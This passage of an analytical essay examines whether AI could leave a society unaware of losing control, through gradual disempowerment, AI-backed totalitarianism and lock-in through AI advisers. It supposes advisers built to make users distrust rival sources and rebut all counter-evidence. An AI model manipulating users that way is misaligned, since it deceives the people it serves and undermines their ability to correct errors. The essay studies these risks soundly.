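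Openness may even lower pay. *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson, 2023) found that wages fell by about 2 per cent after US states protected workers' right to ask about one another's salaries. The paper attributes this to employers bargaining harder, because a raise for one person might lead everyone else to demand the same. Wages fell least in occupations where individuals already had little bargaining power. Couriers who can only accept or refuse an offer probably have less to lose, but Ines's company could still respond to a public comparison by paying everyone €4.20.

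## Whether a whole society could be kept from noticing

Researchers helped Shipt's workers, a consumer group helped Instacart's customers, and a newspaper exposed Greyball. Each time, somebody could see more than the people affected and was free to tell them. Some researchers worry that AI could leave a whole society with nobody in that position.

Suppose most people take most of their questions to one AI system, or to a few whose owners want the same things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that people's beliefs might then depend almost entirely on which systems they used most. Journalists, union officials and judges use the same systems, so Ines can no longer get a different answer from them. If she doubts an answer, she asks another AI to check it. An error that all the systems shared could survive every check people normally make.

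The error would also have to be impossible to correct for it to be permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of regaining it. An error that a society discovers after twenty years is long-lasting but not permanent.

### Three ways it might happen

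*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human participation. About 60 per cent of US economic output pays for labour, a government funded by taxes has reason to keep its taxpayers productive, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and policed the streets, people would lose much of this leverage. The paper compares this to states funded by oil, which can ignore their citizens more easily than other states can.

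Nobody has to plan this. Companies and governments adopt AI because their rivals have. Companies that grow rich this way can use their money to shape laws and public opinion. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer while they lose influence. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

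Stable totalitarianism needs someone in charge, at least to begin with. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, uses the term for a totalitarian regime that lasts for centuries or millennia. Such a regime would have to arise, come to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. War, resistance and the deaths of leaders have brought down earlier totalitarian regimes, and the Nazis ruled Germany for only 12 years. Advanced AI might give a dictator better weapons and surveillance, and could keep pursuing the dictator's goals after the dictator's death. But lasting institutions need not be bad, and Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive.

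People could also cut themselves off from opposing views. If rival companies sold AI advisers to suit different political and religious tastes, an adviser that taught its users to distrust the others would lose fewer customers, so companies would have a reason to build advisers that do this. Eventually, nearly everyone might rely on one adviser to tell them which sources to believe. No single company would control the outcome, though each would have a great deal of power over its own users. This is speculation, and some customers might prefer accurate advisers, such as investors who lose money when they are wrong.

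| Scenario | Does it need a controller? | What has to happen | Must people fail to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | No | AI replaces people in work, government and culture, and they can't reverse it | No, though it would make resistance less likely |
| Stable totalitarianism | Yes | A regime dominates much of the world and outlasts its rivals, its opponents and its founder | No, because force may be enough |
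| Lock-in through AI advisers | No single one | Most people settle on an adviser that turns them against other sources | Yes, at least about their own adviser |

None of these has happened, so the evidence bears only on their parts.

### Not noticing, not stopping it and not minding

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily," mainly because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. For example, people who try to protect jobs through the state will find that companies are using their AI profits to influence the state. Such pressure could keep people from stopping the process, but it doesn't explain why they would fail to notice it.

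Kulveit and colleagues give separate reasons for thinking people could miss the change. A booming economy could hide it, and elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them and draft their laws. In their simplified model, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so a worker who judged by her payslip would feel reassured until quite late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar worry about armed forces, which might not detect small losses of human control until people had given up their authority.

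Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds such passivity implausible because people have repeatedly organised against disruptive technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, rioters smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. These cases are good evidence that people notice machines that threaten their jobs, but weaker evidence that noticing is enough, since Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A weaver could also see the loom replacing him, whereas Ines can't see her company's pricing software.

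Coordination can fail even when everyone understands the problem. All the couriers in Ines's city may know that accepting low offers reduces pay for everyone, and still accept them because they have rent to pay. Countries could face the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to keep their citizens in control, the most powerful economies might be those whose people had the least say. Publishing more information would do little to help in these cases, because people already understand the problem.

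People may also notice the change and not mind. If AI brings cures and cheap goods, many may accept a slow loss of control in exchange. Older people often watch their culture change, dislike some of it and don't stop it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that a culture made mostly by AI, but still for people, is not obviously bad. Anyone who says that people who accept the change have failed to notice something should be able to name a fact that would change those people's minds.

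### How many independent voices there are

For everyone to share one mistake, the AI systems they consult would have to agree, and the Oversight Board's tests showed that at present they often don't. But models with different owners can make the same errors, because developers train them on much of the same text, including the state-media phrases that Waight and colleagues traced. The Google paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliance on similar systems could narrow how a whole society gathers and weighs evidence.

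Asking several AI systems may therefore provide less evidence than it seems to. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, borrows Wittgenstein's example of someone who reads several copies of the same newspaper and grows more confident with each one. Suppose Ines has no idea whether a claim is true, and each AI system answers such questions correctly 80 per cent of the time. If five independent systems all answer that it is true, she can be about 99.9 per cent sure, but only 80 per cent sure if the five are copies of one system.

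Marchal and colleagues add that AI agents might publish material that only seems to come from many independent sources. They also think AI could help people check what they are told, for instance by searching a broker's advice for conflicts of interest. Ines could use such an agent to check her contract, provided the agent didn't come from her own company.

Outside comparisons would have to disappear as well. That is some way off, since Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9 per cent of US news articles are written wholly or partly by AI. Jedlička doubts that AI could affect every country in the same way, because the United States, the European Union and China have such different laws and institutions. People in one place could then learn from what happened in another. This is a strong objection to a single worldwide deception, but a weaker one to gradual disempowerment, in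 which competition could push every country the same way even if each could see what was happening in the others.

Even relatively free societies have failed to notice their governments secretly scoring people for risk. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, describes examples including a Dutch model for detecting welfare fraud and an American programme for scoring air travellers. Legislators learned of these systems only after leaks, and discriminatory features went undetected for years. The leaks are encouraging, but nobody knows how many similar systems have stayed secret.

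Material hardship is harder to hide. In China, people still protest over land seizures, unpaid wages and pollution despite heavy censorship, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*. Workers notice that their wages haven't arrived even if no newspaper reports it. But people can notice hardship without knowing its cause. Ines knows she is short of money and puts it down to a slow week. In relative disempowerment, there might be no hardship to notice.

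### Rulers who mislead themselves

A ruler who frightens people into silence makes it harder for himself to learn what they think. This problem is often called the dictator's dilemma, and it follows from what Kuran calls preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their views in public because of social pressure. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, says the dilemma explains why authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read.

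AI can search millions of posts for signs of discontent. Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Weibo already use it to find and remove sensitive material, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that people who censor themselves leave little for such systems to learn from. Farrell reports that Yang took 10 million Weibo posts and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. Training on more posts of the same kind hardly improved an AI censor's accuracy. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly, though Farrell gives no figures.

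Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* argues that more repression leaves less useful information in the data. If that is right, a censor benefits from having a freer society elsewhere to learn from, and a regime that ruled the whole world would not have one.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, add that even very accurate software would flag many more innocent people than real threats. If a million people include ten real threats to the regime, and software classifies 99 per cent of people correctly, it will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then either ignore most of the alerts or harass thousands of innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the problem when they say that no amount of processing power can change it, because software that was right 99.99 per cent of the time would flag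 only about 100 innocent people, and the police could question them all in a week or two.

Heavy control also attracts attention. During the pandemic, Chinese authorities used a phone app that showed a red code to keep people at home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns, and on 7 December the government dropped many of its restrictions. In Iran, the government installed cameras that used AI to detect women without headscarves, but women kept defying the headscarf rule. When huge protests broke out in January 2026, the regime survived by shooting people, and Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

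This is good evidence that surveillance and censorship don't keep people from noticing that they are oppressed. It is also evidence that a government can stay in power after people notice. A misinformed ruler may make bad decisions for decades without losing power, and the Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949. The dilemma is even less of an obstacle to gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require a ruler.

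80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1 per cent. It reached this figure by multiplying several rough guesses, including a 5 per cent chance that a dictator who tried to entrench a regime with AI would succeed. It says the estimate is low partly because it expects people to resist. The economist Bryan Caplan has guessed that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

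### Sources that people can reach but don't trust

Many of these objections assume that people will believe a better source if one exists. Nguyen explains why they might not. In what he calls an epistemic bubble, people don't hear from some sources. The Facebook users who thought their friends had gone quiet were in a similar position, and seeing the missing posts was enough to correct them. In an echo chamber, people may hear from outsiders constantly but have learned to regard them as dishonest or malicious.

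Leaders can even turn disagreement into support. A leader who predicts that outsiders will call the group a cult earns more trust from followers when outsiders do so. In 2016 Edgar Welch took a rifle into a Washington pizza restaurant to look for a child sex ring that members of an online forum had said was there. He found no captive children and gave himself up. Members of the forum decided that he was an actor hired to discredit them.

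Nguyen argues that someone in an echo chamber can read the other side's news every day and believe none of it. Some researchers have dismissed worries about echo chambers because people on the left and right visit many of the same news sites, but in Nguyen's view that is evidence only against bubbles. Rivalry between AI companies would be poor protection for the same reason. An adviser could tell Ines that every other assistant works for the delivery companies, and have a rebuttal ready for each new piece of evidence. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment suggests this might take little effort, since a short warning about political bias made people resist ChatGPT's arguments.

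A person can end up in an echo chamber without reasoning badly. Nguyen imagines a teenager whose parents and teachers all belong to an echo chamber. She investigates new sources energetically but judges them by what she learned at home, so each one strengthens her belief that outsiders can't be trusted. AI tutors and made-to-order books could make such an upbringing easier to arrange.

Some people do get out. Derek Black, the son of a neo-Nazi, was a teenage radio star in the white nationalist movement. Most students at college shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, kept inviting Black to Shabbat dinners. Black slowly came to trust Stevenson and eventually left the movement. Nguyen concludes that an outsider has to win a person's trust before evidence can do much good. Someone who confides mainly in an AI adviser may meet fewer people who could win that trust.

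Nguyen's account draws on a study of American conservative media, and he doesn't estimate how many people live in echo chambers. His account also explains a group's errors better than a whole society's, because an echo chamber needs outsiders to distrust. If advisers sorted everyone into rival groups, each group would probably be wrong about different things and quick to point out the others' mistakes. Some group might still know the truth about most questions, but few people outside that group would accept it from them.

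### What to look for

If people had failed to notice something important, their society would look to them much as it would if there were nothing to notice. This makes the argument hard to refute as a whole, but researchers can test its parts. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of the economy, the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Those figures would show whether people were losing influence. To find out whether people had noticed, researchers would also have to ask them what they thought was happening.

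| What to measure | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of the economy, and what people believe it to be | It falls for years while most people think it is stable | It holds steady, or people notice the fall early |
| Mistakes by rival AI systems on questions with known answers | The systems make the same mistakes | Their mistakes differ, so comparing answers exposes them |
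| What people do when they doubt an AI's answer | They ask another AI trained on similar data | They consult original records or people with first-hand knowledge |
| How long hidden government or company systems stay hidden | Longer than in the past | No longer than in the past |
| How users of one AI adviser react to sound evidence from another | They trust their own adviser more | They change their minds |

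An experiment could help separate not noticing from the other two explanations. Researchers would show a random half of a national sample independently checked figures on how much influence people had lost. They would then ask everyone in the sample whether they wanted to reverse the change, and whether they would make sacrifices to do so if everyone else did too. If the figures made many more people want a reversal, those people had not noticed the loss. If most people in both halves wanted a reversal but would make sacrifices for it only if others did, the obstacle would be coordination. People who saw the figures and still didn't want a reversal would be hard to describe as deceived, unless the researchers could name something else they didn't know.
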